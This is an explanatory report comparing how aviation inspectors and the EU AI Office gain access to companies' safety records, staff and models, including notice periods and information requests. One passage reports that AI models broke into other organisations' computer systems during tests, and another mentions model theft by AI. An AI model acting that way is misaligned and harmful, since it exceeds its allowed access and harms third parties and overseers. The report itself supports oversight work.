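# What aviation inspectors and the EU AI Office may see inside the companies they oversee

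## Safety rules on paper and in practice, and who checks them

Airlines and the companies that build the most capable AI models write a large part of their own safety rules. Public authorities set general duties, and each company works out which hazards its business creates, what it will do about each one, and which manager may accept the remaining risk. To judge whether a company is safe, an official has to find out whether its rules are adequate and whether everyone follows them.

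Aviation inspectors have long had the right to enter an airline's premises, read its records and check its aircraft and crews. The nearest equivalent for AI dates from 2 August 2026, when the European Commission gained powers to demand documents from AI developers and examine their models. It uses these powers through its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models and certain products built on them. Aviation is a useful comparison because its inspectors have had decades to learn which kinds of access reveal what a company does, rather than only what it has written down.

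### An airline's safety management system

In aviation, an operator is a company, such as an airline, that holds a certificate to fly aircraft commercially. The aviation authority is the public body that certifies and inspects operators. In the United States this is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and in the EU it is usually a national authority.

US airlines must run a safety management system (SMS). The Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety Management Systems* (2015) defines it as a "formal, top-down, organization-wide approach to managing safety risk" and to making sure the risk controls work. The safety policy, one of its four components, sets out the company's objectives and who answers for what, and the operator's accountable executive signs it. That person must have the final say over flight operations and control the money and staff needed for them, so a safety manager without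 a budget cannot hold the role.

Companies apply safety risk management to new or changed systems. Staff describe the system, identify its hazards, estimate how severe and how likely the harm would be, and decide whether the company can accept the risk. If it cannot, they design a control and, before introducing it, must judge whether it would make the risk acceptable. In safety assurance, the company checks itself by monitoring and auditing its operations, investigating incidents and running a confidential channel for employees to report hazards. When it finds a control that does not work, it repeats the risk management procedure. Safety promotion covers training and communication.

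A US airline must maintain its safety management system (SMS) for as long as it has permission to fly, and must give the FAA, on request, information showing that the SMS meets the regulation. In 2024 the FAA extended these requirements to commuter and charter operators and to certain aircraft manufacturers. Existing companies in those groups have until 28 May 2027 to comply.

The FAA oversees more than 8,800 operating certificates through the procedures and software of its *Safety Assurance System (SAS)*. A principal inspector plans the checks on an operator according to risk, and other inspectors collect the data. The FAA's *Air Carrier Oversight* divides the work into three tasks: verifying that an applicant can operate safely before it receives a certificate, checking periodically that the operator still meets the rules when circumstances change, and validating how programmes perform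 after the FAA has accepted them.

### An AI developer's safety framework

EU law separates AI models from the products that people use. *Article 3*, the list of definitions in the EU's AI Act of 2024, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can build into many other products. An AI system is a product that turns inputs into outputs such as text, predictions or decisions. A chatbot is an AI system, and the language model inside it is a general-purpose AI model. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, normally count as systems too because, according to the European Commission, they typically contain a general-purpose model and have some form of interface. The provider is the company that develops the model or system and places it on the EU market under its own name.

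National authorities enforce the AI Act's rules on AI systems, while the Commission alone enforces those on general-purpose models, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a European Parliament research note (Marcelin, 2026). In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the AI Office also oversee some AI systems, namely those whose provider also made the underlying model and those inside very large online platforms and search engines.

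The heaviest duties fall on providers of models with systemic risk, which are models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones and could therefore do large-scale damage, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights. The law presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). Independent experts drafted the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's Code of Practice that deals with these models, on the assumption that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They also warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to increase its AI safety unit to 100 staff.

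Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires these providers to evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks, record and report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The article does not mention a safety framework. That comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document of July 2025. Until a European standard replaces the code, providers may rely on it to demonstrate that they meet the Article 55 duties. Providers outside the code must show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance, and can expect more requests for information. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), and in May 2026 Meta was the most prominent developer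 that had not signed.

A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out how it will assess severe risks from its models and what it will do when the models reach set thresholds. For risks such as help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks or loss of human control over a model, signatories must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They must describe the safeguards each tier requires and name who is responsible. They may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, wrote an example for a hypothetical developer, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025).

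The code prefers to make the heads of research or product answer for the risks their work creates, while a senior executive who runs neither monitors how the company handles those risks. This guards against leaving the monitoring to an executive with a motive to release. In aviation, the accountable executive runs the whole operation, which guards against leaving safety to an officer without power.

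Signatories must give the AI Office their unredacted framework within five business days of approving it. By the time they place a model on the market, they must normally also submit a Model Report that justifies the decision to release it and describes how they reached that decision. They also keep track of their processes and key decisions and provide this information on request, but they need not hold it in one place beforehand.

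The AI Office reviews a developer's framework, but the law binds developers to their frameworks less tightly than it binds airlines to their safety management systems (SMS). An airline that ignores its own risk controls violates a federal regulation that requires it to ensure it complies with them. A developer that ignores its own framework breaks a commitment under a voluntary code, and the Commission would probably still have to show that the developer violated the AI Act itself before fining it.

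### From duties to powers

The duties of model providers, including those in Article 55, took effect on 2 August 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that new models released from that date had to comply, but the European Commission could not enforce the rules for another year. According to the Commission, the AI Office received information from providers during that time and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them to improve how they assess and reduce risk. It regards these dialogues as its first choice and may use formal powers where they are not sufficient.

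The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the obligations for high-risk AI systems and added on-site inspections for some AI systems. It did not delay the Commission's powers over models, which began on 2 August 2026. Since then the Commission has been able to request information, request access to a model to evaluate it, require measures to reduce risk, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. It can also have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

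The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) entered into force a week later, on 10 August 2026. It sets out in detail how providers give access to a model and how the Commission chooses outside experts.

### What a company has written and what its staff do

FAA inspectors routinely assess operators both on paper and in practice. The FAA's *Safety Assurance System (SAS) Phase 3 Assessment Determination Matrix* (2019) distinguishes two kinds of assessment. In a design assessment, the principal inspector judges whether an operator's system, as designed, meets the standard for approval. In a performance assessment, the inspector judges whether the system works as the regulations intend and keeps risk to an acceptable level. An operator with an excellent manual can pass on design but fail on performance if its night shift does not follow the manual.

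Inspectors grade both design and performance from 0 to 7, according to how much harm a problem could do and how often it is likely to recur. The two scales differ in the middle. If a problem could do moderate harm but will seldom recur, the inspector rejects a design that contains it, but affirms an operator's performance on condition that the operator acts on the problem. A likely reason is that a flaw in a written procedure affects everyone who follows it, while a lapse in performance may happen only once. Inspectors base these judgments partly on random inspections and en-route inspections, in which an inspector observes a crew from inside the aircraft during a normal flight.

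The Code of Practice makes almost the same distinction. Signatories must assess their framework at least every 12 months after they place a model on the market, and sooner if they have grounds to think it no longer works, such as a serious incident. They assess whether its measures suit the risks (adequacy) and whether they have followed it (adherence). The adherence part must cover every departure from the framework since the last assessment and the reasons for it, and include a plan to correct the problem if the company might depart from the framework again.

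Airlines audit themselves, but the FAA also sends its own inspectors to collect data and reaches its own conclusion about performance. Under the code, by contrast, the developer assesses its own adherence. Signatories must send the AI Office their framework and every update to it, but the European Commission does not list the adherence assessment among the documents they must send unprompted. The AI Office could presumably ask for it as part of the company's record of processes and decisions. The assessment would be useful, but it would still be the company's own account of its lapses.

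### A rule at an AI developer, a rule at an airline

Two invented companies illustrate the problem. Under the AI developer's framework, once a model passes a set capability threshold, nobody may use it, even inside the company, until staff have tested its safeguards and a named officer has signed. This rule is consistent with the code, which counts a signatory's own use of a model as use. It is less clear how far the AI Act itself covers unreleased models. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research or development before they reach the market, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* indicates that the rules can cover models used in some internal processes, such as those essential to providing a service to others.

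Under the airline's rule, when mechanics defer a repair, somebody must assess the risk and an authorised person must sign before the aircraft flies. Real regulations are similar. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Inoperable instruments and equipment*, a US airliner may not take off with a broken instrument unless it has an approved minimum equipment list, which names the items that may be out of order in flight. The FAA must also authorise the operator to use the list, according to the FAA's *Development and Use of an Operator's MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023). In Britain, which kept the EU's rules on this point, mechanics must repair any defect that seriously endangers a flight before the aircraft flies again. Under the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *M.A.403 Aircraft defects*, only authorised certifying staff may decide which other repairs can wait, except in cases that a minimum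 equipment list covers. The authority's guidance, *AMC M.A.301(b) Continuing airworthiness tasks*, adds that operators should consider the combined effect of several postponed repairs on one aircraft.

Staff can break either rule and still leave a complete file. At the airline, a supervisor might sign after the aircraft has landed and enter an earlier time, or approve a whole night's deferrals without reading them. At the developer, the officer might rely on tests staff ran on an earlier version of the model, or receive the form a week after engineers started using the model. To detect such breaches, an inspector could seek access to five things.

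| Access to | At the airline | At the AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Records | The deferral form, the risk assessment and the aircraft's technical log | The safeguard tests, the officer's approval and the logs of who used the model and when |
| Premises | The hangar and the maintenance office | The offices and computing facilities where staff run the model |
| People | The mechanic who found the fault and the person who signed | The testers, the officer and the engineers waiting for the model |
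| Live operations | A crew preparing and flying the aircraft with the repair outstanding | Employees using the model in their daily work |
| The technical object | The aircraft, with its faulty part | The model, with its safeguards |

Of the five, the records take the least effort to inspect and are the easiest for a company to prepare, because the company writes most of them. Machine-made logs are harder to tidy up than signed forms, but an inspector has to know they exist before asking for them.

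An inspector can learn much more from examining an aircraft than from testing an AI model. At the airline, the inspector can compare a broken part with the log. Testing a model can show whether its safeguards hold today, but not whether engineers were using it before the officer signed. To find that out, an inspector needs the usage logs, an employee willing to talk, or a chance to watch the work as it happens.

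## When an inspector may start looking, and with what notice

Inspectors need the right to start an inspection before they can read usage logs or watch a night shift. How long a company has to prepare depends on what they must establish first and whom they must tell.

### Access as a condition of the certificate

In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Conducting tests and inspections* (2024) allows the FAA to inspect or test an airline "at any time or place" to determine whether the airline complies with the law, its certificate and its operations specifications, which set out the kinds of flying the FAA has authorised. The regulation requires neither suspicion nor notice. It also requires the airline to have a current list of where each required record is and who is responsible for it, so an inspector who arrives unexpectedly can find the right file and person. For commuter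 and charter operators, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Inspections and tests* also requires every employee to allow inspections, expressly including those en route.

European operators have a similar duty. *ORO.GEN.140 Access*, an EU rule that Britain kept and the UK Civil Aviation Authority publishes, requires an operator to grant access at any time to any facility, aircraft, document or procedure relevant to its certified activity. The duty also covers contracted work, so inspectors can examine maintenance that an airline hires another company to do.

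In the EU, an operator's certificate stays valid only while the operator complies with the rules and gives the authority access. An airline therefore accepts inspection when it applies for the certificate, and an inspection does not imply suspicion.

If a US airline does not produce a required record on request, the FAA has grounds to suspend all or part of its certificate. The U.S. Code's *Amendments, modifications, suspensions, and revocations of certificates* requires the FAA to first tell the airline its reasons and hear its answer, except in an emergency. The airline can then appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency, which must decide within 60 days. The FAA's order has no effect during the appeal unless the FAA declares an emergency, in which case it applies at once. The airline then has 48 hours to ask the Board to review the declaration, and the Board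 has five days to rule. None of these safeguards requires the FAA to give notice of an inspection.

In Britain, the CAA's *ARO.GEN.350 Findings and corrective actions* lists a refusal to open facilities as a level 1 finding only if it happens during normal operating hours and after two written requests. Level 1 is the more serious of two grades and can lead to an operator losing its certificate. Falsifying documents to obtain a certificate is also a level 1 finding. An operator that refused an inspector entry at 2 a.m. would still break its duty to grant access, but it would have some time to change its mind before the refusal automatically became a level 1 finding.

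### How often inspectors come

Aviation authorities inspect operators routinely, whether or not anyone has complained. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 965/2012* (2012) requires each national authority to run an oversight programme that reflects the operator's risks and the results of earlier checks, with unannounced inspections where appropriate. The authority plans this work in cycles of at most 24 months, and may shorten the cycle if the operator's safety performance declines.

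The authority may extend the cycle to 36 months if, over the previous 24, the operator has managed its hazards effectively, kept control of all changes, received no level 1 finding and corrected problems on time. The cycle can reach 48 months if the operator also has an approved system for continuously reporting its safety and compliance to the authority. The extension to 48 months replaces some inspection with self-reporting, but only for operators that inspectors have already checked. The cycle is the time allowed for the whole programme, so individual visits may come much more often.

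British guidance, the CAA's *AMC2 ARO.GEN.305(b) Oversight programme*, recommends assigning a specific inspector to each operator and lets the authority decide whether to give notice of an audit. Each inspection should be a "deep cut" through selected items, and the programme should cover flights, training, documents and parked aircraft. Inspectors should look especially closely at an operator in its first few months and increase their checks when an operator is in financial difficulty, although a shortage of money does not in itself break a safety rule.

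The FAA also plans its checks according to risk. Suspicion leads to checks beyond the planned ones. In the EU, for example, an authority must carry out a ramp inspection of any aircraft it suspects of breaking the rules.

An airline therefore knows that inspectors will come, and probably knows their names. Under the EU rules, its accountable manager also meets the authority during each cycle. But the airline might not know the day of the next inspection.

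### The steps for an AI model

Companies do not need a certificate to release a general-purpose AI model in the EU, so they have not accepted inspection in return for one. The Commission instead has a series of powers over models, each with its own conditions.

| Step | What the law requires first | What the provider learns |
|---|---|---|
| Technical compliance dialogue | Nothing | The subjects that concern the AI Office |
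| Structured dialogue (optional) | Nothing | That a formal request may follow |
| Request for information | The provider's documentation, or other information necessary to assess compliance | The purpose, the items wanted, the deadline and the possible fines |
| Evaluation of the model | Consultation of the AI Board, and either insufficient information or an investigation of systemic risk | The purpose and reasons, the kind of access wanted, the deadline and the possible fines |

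The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical compliance dialogues as "a first tool of choice" because they let the AI Office assess compliance and clarify questions while supporting providers' efforts. The Commission expected to continue them after August 2026 and, if anything, to intensify them. This makes sense because the rules are new and neither side yet has much experience of what an adequate risk assessment looks like. A company will also probably explain a half-finished method more freely to an official who is not collecting evidence against it. The drawback is that the company largely chooses what the official hears.

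Under the AI Act, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with a provider before requesting information, access to a model or, under *Article 93*, a measure such as withdrawing the model from the market. Before an access request, the talks cover the provider's internal testing, safeguards and other procedures for reducing risk. The Commission has five years to fine a provider for a breach, and inviting the provider to a structured dialogue restarts that period under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the act on evaluations and proceedings that took effect in August.

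Under *Article 91*, the Commission may request the documentation that the AI Act requires providers to draw up, and any further information it needs to assess compliance, even if it does not suspect a breach. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts these fines at up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. They apply to answers to the formal request, not to answers given in the dialogue before it.

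Under *Article 92*, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it evaluates a model. It may evaluate a model to check whether the provider complies with the Act, but only if it found the information it gathered under Article 91 insufficient. It may also evaluate the most capable models to investigate systemic risks, without first requesting information. For those models, it could go straight from consulting the Board to requesting access. It would still have to give reasons, but the reason could be an open question about what the model can do rather than evidence that the company broke a rule.

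The access request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for failing to provide access. For legal certainty and proportionality, the implementing regulation also requires the Commission to specify the technical means of access, which can extend to the model's weights. There is no minimum notice period. The Commission sets the deadline after considering the provider's right to be heard and the need for speed. It may grant more time if the provider asks before the deadline and gives good reasons, and if the delay would not harm the investigation.

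The Commission can use all these powers before it opens formal proceedings. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act, it can order a company to keep a model off the market before proceedings begin.

### The scientific panel's alerts

The AI Office can also act on a warning from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise it. The Commission appointed them on 1 June 2026, according to the overview *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Under *Article 90*, the panel may issue a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for being classified as a model with systemic risk. The alert must set out the relevant facts. After informing the Board, the Commission may use any of its powers to look into the matter, but does not have to.

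Panel members may prepare alerts on their own initiative. Because an alert can have serious consequences for a provider, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of the panel to issue one, or 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. To request documents, the member in charge of a task needs the backing of only a third of the panel, and the AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate.

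The panel therefore depends partly on the AI Office, which it is meant to alert. Its members can form a suspicion from published research or their own tests of released models, but they can see a provider's internal documents only if the AI Office requests them.

### The first requests, August to December 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both companies told the Commission before they told the public. Commission officials said on 31 July, two days before their enforcement powers began, that they might follow up more formally.

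Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, and describes the supervision before then as very cooperative. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests.

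The Commission wrote to more than 30 companies, which looks more like routine surveillance than an investigation of suspects, but it did not write to every provider. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, explained that officials had already held close dialogue with some developers in recent months, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Good contact with the AI Office therefore spared some companies the formal letter and its threat of fines for misleading answers, whereas an airline in regular contact with its assigned inspector is still subject to inspection.

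In October, OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about the summer's incidents, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described as the first test of the EU's rules. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes that report, says the AI Office had found the documents that the two companies volunteered insufficient. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had asked both companies for more details on how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since.

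By 6 December, more than four months after the companies' briefings, the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal proceedings could open that month or in January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information", which is the first formal step. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups called on the EU to follow up the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines, and to build the capacity to verify what providers say about themselves.

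### The case for surprise and the case for stated reasons

Unannounced inspections are more likely to catch occasional violations. If night staff at an airline backdate a signature on one night in ten, an inspector who arrives on a random night has a 10% chance of picking a night when it happens, and ten such visits have a 65% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.9^10). If the airline hears about each visit the day before, a supervisor can make sure that staff follow the rules on those ten nights, and the chance falls towards zero however often the inspector comes. Unannounced visits also deter violations, because staff who cannot tell which nights inspectors will choose have a reason to follow the rules every night. This assumes that an inspector who is present would notice the backdating, which a careful supervisor might still hide.

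Requiring officials to write down why access is necessary protects companies against arbitrary searches. It makes it harder to use a safety inspection to satisfy curiosity or help a competitor, and it gives a company that thinks the reason inadequate something specific to challenge in court. AI developers need this protection more than airlines do, because a copy of a model's weights is close to a copy of the product, while a maintenance log has little commercial value. Having to define the request also helps the AI Office, which cannot read everything. In July 2026 it was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to Fortune (2026).

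The two designs can be combined, because officials can write down their reasons without sending them ahead. In competition cases, the Commission's inspectors may already arrive unannounced with a written decision stating the subject and purpose of the inspection. Under the AI Act's rules on models, the provider must receive the reasons before it gives access. This protects the company from arbitrary demands but also gives it advance warning.

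The effect of that warning depends on the kind of evidence. A company cannot change what a machine recorded three weeks ago without tampering with the log, and it risks a fine if it sends the AI Office an altered log. Notice undermines an inspection much more when the inspector wants to see how people normally work, because they can work differently until the inspection ends.

### Who would know that a check was coming

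At the invented airline, a supervisor signs deferred repairs after the aircraft has left and enters an earlier time. An inspector decides to visit the hangar at 2 a.m. and compare the forms with the aircraft on the ground. Only the inspector and perhaps a few colleagues know in advance. The supervisor finds out when security calls from the gate, and may have ten minutes. That is enough time to complete one missing form, but not to stop an aircraft that has already taken off without a signature. If the authority announced the audit instead, it would decide how much notice the supervisor got.

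At the invented AI developer, engineers start using a model a week before the named officer approves it, and one of them reports this through the AI Office's whistleblower tool. If the AI Office begins with its usual dialogue, the company's compliance staff learn at the first meeting what it is interested in. A formal letter may come weeks later. OpenAI and Anthropic had roughly ten weeks between briefing the Commission and receiving the October requests. The letter would then set a further deadline for the developer's reply.

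The company could use that time to stop the practice and then truthfully describe its current procedure. The usage logs would still reveal the earlier breach if the letter asked for them. If it asked only for evidence of approval, the signed form might be enough.

The AI Office could move faster by skipping both dialogues and setting a short deadline. If the model belongs to the most capable class, the Office could instead consult the Board and request access directly. The provider would still know before the evaluators began, because its own staff would have to open the access. The Commission can require the company to switch off logging of what the evaluators do, but the company would still know that tests were happening. The 2026 amendment introduced on-site inspections for some AI systems, but these do not extend to models. The AI Office therefore has no equivalent of the 2 a.m. visit,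 and engineers who had not been waiting for the signature could have started doing so by the time its letter arrived.

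## Obtaining and reading records

An FAA inspector can start from the airline's own list of required records, available at its principal base of operations. The Code of Federal Regulations also requires whoever maintains a record to produce it, whether that person is an employee or an outsider the airline uses for the work. The inspector can ask a maintenance clerk for the records of last month's deferred repairs and choose which ones to read.

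The AI Office has no such list. It writes to the company, so what it learns depends heavily on how it words the letter.

### What an airline has to keep

Most of an airline's required records concern particular aircraft and flights. Under Part 121 of the US aviation regulations, which covers scheduled airlines, the captain must ensure that faults noticed in flight are entered in the aircraft's maintenance log. Whoever acts on a fault must record what they did. The airline must keep the dispatch release, which authorises a flight, for at least three months, and most maintenance records for a year or until the work is repeated. A supervisor can easily alter one of these forms, but keeping it consistent with the log and the dispatch release for the same night is harder.

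The safety management system (SMS) produces further records. Part 5 of the same regulations sets how long the airline must keep them.

| SMS record | Minimum time the airline keeps it |
|---|---|
| Results of risk management, such as risk assessments and the controls chosen | As long as the control remains relevant to the operation |
| Results of safety assurance, such as audits and investigations | Five years |
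| Each employee's safety training | As long as the person works there |
| Safety communications to staff | 24 months |

The risk management records show why the airline adopted a rule, such as the invented airline's rule that somebody must assess a deferred repair before the aircraft flies. The safety assurance records show what the airline has since learned about whether staff follow the rule. Suppose an internal audit found backdated signatures in March, and an inspector finds the same practice in September. The backdating alone might be one supervisor's bad habit. From the audit report, the inspector can tell that managers knew about it for six months and did not stop it, a much more serious finding about the SMS.

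### Safety data the FAA does not use for punishment

Many airlines run a flight operational quality assurance (FOQA) programme, in which they routinely analyse data recorded during flights to find problems such as approaches flown too fast. Under section 13.401 of the FAA's regulations, an airline with an approved programme must give the FAA aggregate data with identifying details removed. The FAA may not use FOQA data to penalise the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

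Employees' reports have similar protection. Under an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), a mechanic or pilot can report a mistake to a committee that includes the airline, the FAA and usually the union. If the committee accepts the report, the FAA normally seeks a correction instead of a penalty. The protection does not cover crimes or intentional disregard for safety. Part 193 of the regulations also lets the FAA withhold voluntarily submitted information from the public.

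The EU has comparable rules. Regulation No 376/2014 on occurrence reporting bars member states from bringing proceedings over unintentional breaches they learn of only through a report, unless national criminal law applies. Airlines flying aeroplanes above 27 tonnes must monitor flight data under a non-punitive programme.

Authorities accept these limits because much of the information would otherwise go unreported. A mechanic who signed a form late may be the only person who knows about it, and will probably keep quiet if a report could end in a fine or the loss of a licence. By giving up some penalties, the authority learns about errors that no inspector would have found. An inspector who reads in a protected report that the night shift backdates forms cannot simply use that report as evidence, but the FAA can still investigate independently and inspect the maintenance log and other required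 records.

### What an AI developer writes down

Article 53 of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to document how it trained and tested the model, give information to companies that build products on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 also requires records of adversarial testing and serious incidents.

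The Code of Practice specifies documents for meeting these duties. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* covers the model documentation that all providers need. Signatories must keep old versions of this documentation for ten years, according to the law firm Kennedys. The documents most relevant to a safety framework come from the code's section on systemic risk, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces.

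| Document | How it reaches the AI Office | How long the signatory keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework and its updates | The signatory sends it within five business days of approval | No stated period |
| Model Report | The signatory normally sends it by the time of release | No stated period |
| Information on serious incidents | The signatory reports in stages, beginning 2 to 15 days after learning that its model was involved | At least five years |
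| Detailed descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards | On request | At least ten years after release |
| Processes and key decisions in managing risk | On request | No clearly stated period |

Besides justifying the release, signatories must state in the Model Report the conditions under which that justification would fail. They must give all evaluation results relevant to the risks, explain how they scored the tests, and attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more. Although the company draws the samples itself, an official can use them to check whether an answer the company scored as a refusal really was one.

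Each update to the framework or the Model Report needs a changelog with a version number, a date and the reasons for the change, so an official can see whether a developer relaxed a threshold shortly before a model would have crossed it. Signatories must also update the Model Report on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model is unchanged or a better one is about to replace it.

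The AI Office receives a developer's case for releasing a model without having to ask, whereas the FAA generally has to request an airline's risk assessments. The documents required by the code contain much less detail about daily conduct. Signatories must describe how they have used a model, including to develop or evaluate other models, but the code does not expressly require them to log which employee used which version and when.

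Developers also have less reason than airlines to write down their own lapses. If a developer records a departure from its framework in its periodic assessment, the AI Office may hold that against it. Under the code's recitals, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the recitals do not extend this to departures from the framework. The law offers some encouragement, because the Commission must consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. But a cautious lawyer might advise describing a skipped safeguard test as a "process improvement opportunity", and the AI Office would then learn little from the assessment.

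Companies that have not signed the code have no agreed set of documents to provide. Under European Commission guidance, they use EU SEND, a secure file-transfer service, to submit a report on how they intend to comply. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act, so the AI Office can also look beyond the documents a signatory provides.

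### What Article 91 lets the AI Office demand

Article 91 covers the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require, as well as "any additional information that is necessary" for assessing compliance. The second category is much broader because it includes information the company has not already written down. The AI Office can ask a developer to explain a decision, calculate a figure or export data from a computer system.

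The main limit on a request is that the information must be "necessary" for assessing compliance with the AI Act, and a safety framework is not itself law. If a signatory relies on the code to demonstrate compliance, records showing whether it followed its framework seem clearly relevant. A provider that has not signed the code could argue that an internal sign-off rule is a private matter, and the AI Office would then have to connect the rule to a legal duty, such as the Article 55 duty to mitigate systemic risks.

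Article 91 applies only to the provider, so a company that rents computers to the developer, or an outside laboratory that tested the model, has no duty to answer under it. The provider's authorised representatives reply to the request. Lawyers may send the information on the provider's behalf, but the provider remains fully responsible if it is wrong, incomplete or misleading. The engineer who maintains the usage logs need not be involved, whereas an airline's record keeper must personally produce the file.

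The AI Office has no list like the FAA's, but in its first letter to a developer it could request an inventory of the records that the safety framework generates. The inventory would give the system that stores each record, the person responsible and the date on which the company will delete it. Getting it would take longer than consulting the FAA's list, but officials would know which logs exist before deciding what to request.

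A developer might erase usage logs after 90 days for ordinary reasons of cost or privacy, in which case a letter sent on 24 August would be too late to obtain any from April. The code addresses this problem for incidents. It warns that relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of one, so signatories must collect it beforehand. No similar rule requires companies to keep the routine logs that would show an engineer using a model too early.

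Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores a request or answers it wrongly can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, the same maximum as for breaking the main rules. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million, but the article contains only the higher figures. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

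### The letters of 24 August 2026

The Commission did not name the 30 or more companies that received its first formal requests. A spokesman said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when journalists asked whether they had received a request.

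Virkkunen described what the Commission asked AI developers in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models and physical infrastructure, above all against model theft by people or AI. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor the use of their models after release.

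The Commission wrote about copyright to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions. Because it chose some recipients for these omissions, the letters look less like a routine survey than one would expect from their number.

Mätzler, who reported the extra Article 55 questions for providers of models with systemic risk, takes the letters as a sign that the AI Office expects companies to have determined whether their models count as general-purpose or systemic-risk models, drafted their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the code or found another way to comply with its three chapters.

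The safety questions that Virkkunen described are about how a company manages something, and a company can answer them truthfully by describing its procedure. They are a sensible start for an authority that needs to know each developer's arrangements. They resemble the FAA's assessment of an operator's design, and the answers reveal little about performance unless the AI Office then requests the records that the procedure should have produced. The October requests about the summer's break-ins were closer to a request for records, since they concerned specific events. Christoph warned in May that the whole regime could produce paperwork that meets a legal requirement but gives no one useful safety information.

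### When a "simple request" is binding

The August letters were titled "Simple request for information", which could easily mislead a company. In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request, and the Commission has to adopt a formal decision to compel a reply. Under Article 91, which makes no such distinction, the provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so.

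Press accounts differ slightly from this. Euractiv reported that companies are legally obliged to answer, but that the Commission would send a new request if they didn't, and they would risk a fine only after that. Neither article requires a second request. The Commission may well send one anyway, because a reminder takes little effort and would make a fine easier to defend, but a provider that ignored the first request would have no guarantee of a second.

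The AI Act does allow a simple request in the older sense, but in a different article, Article 75a, which the 2026 amendment added. It covers the AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a chatbot whose provider also developed the underlying model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*, the AI Office can seek information about those systems by simple request or by decision.

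| | Article 91 request | Article 75a simple request | Article 75a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | General-purpose AI models | Certain AI systems | Certain AI systems |
| Must the company answer? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Which faults in an answer can lead to a fine? | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | Incorrect or misleading information | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information |

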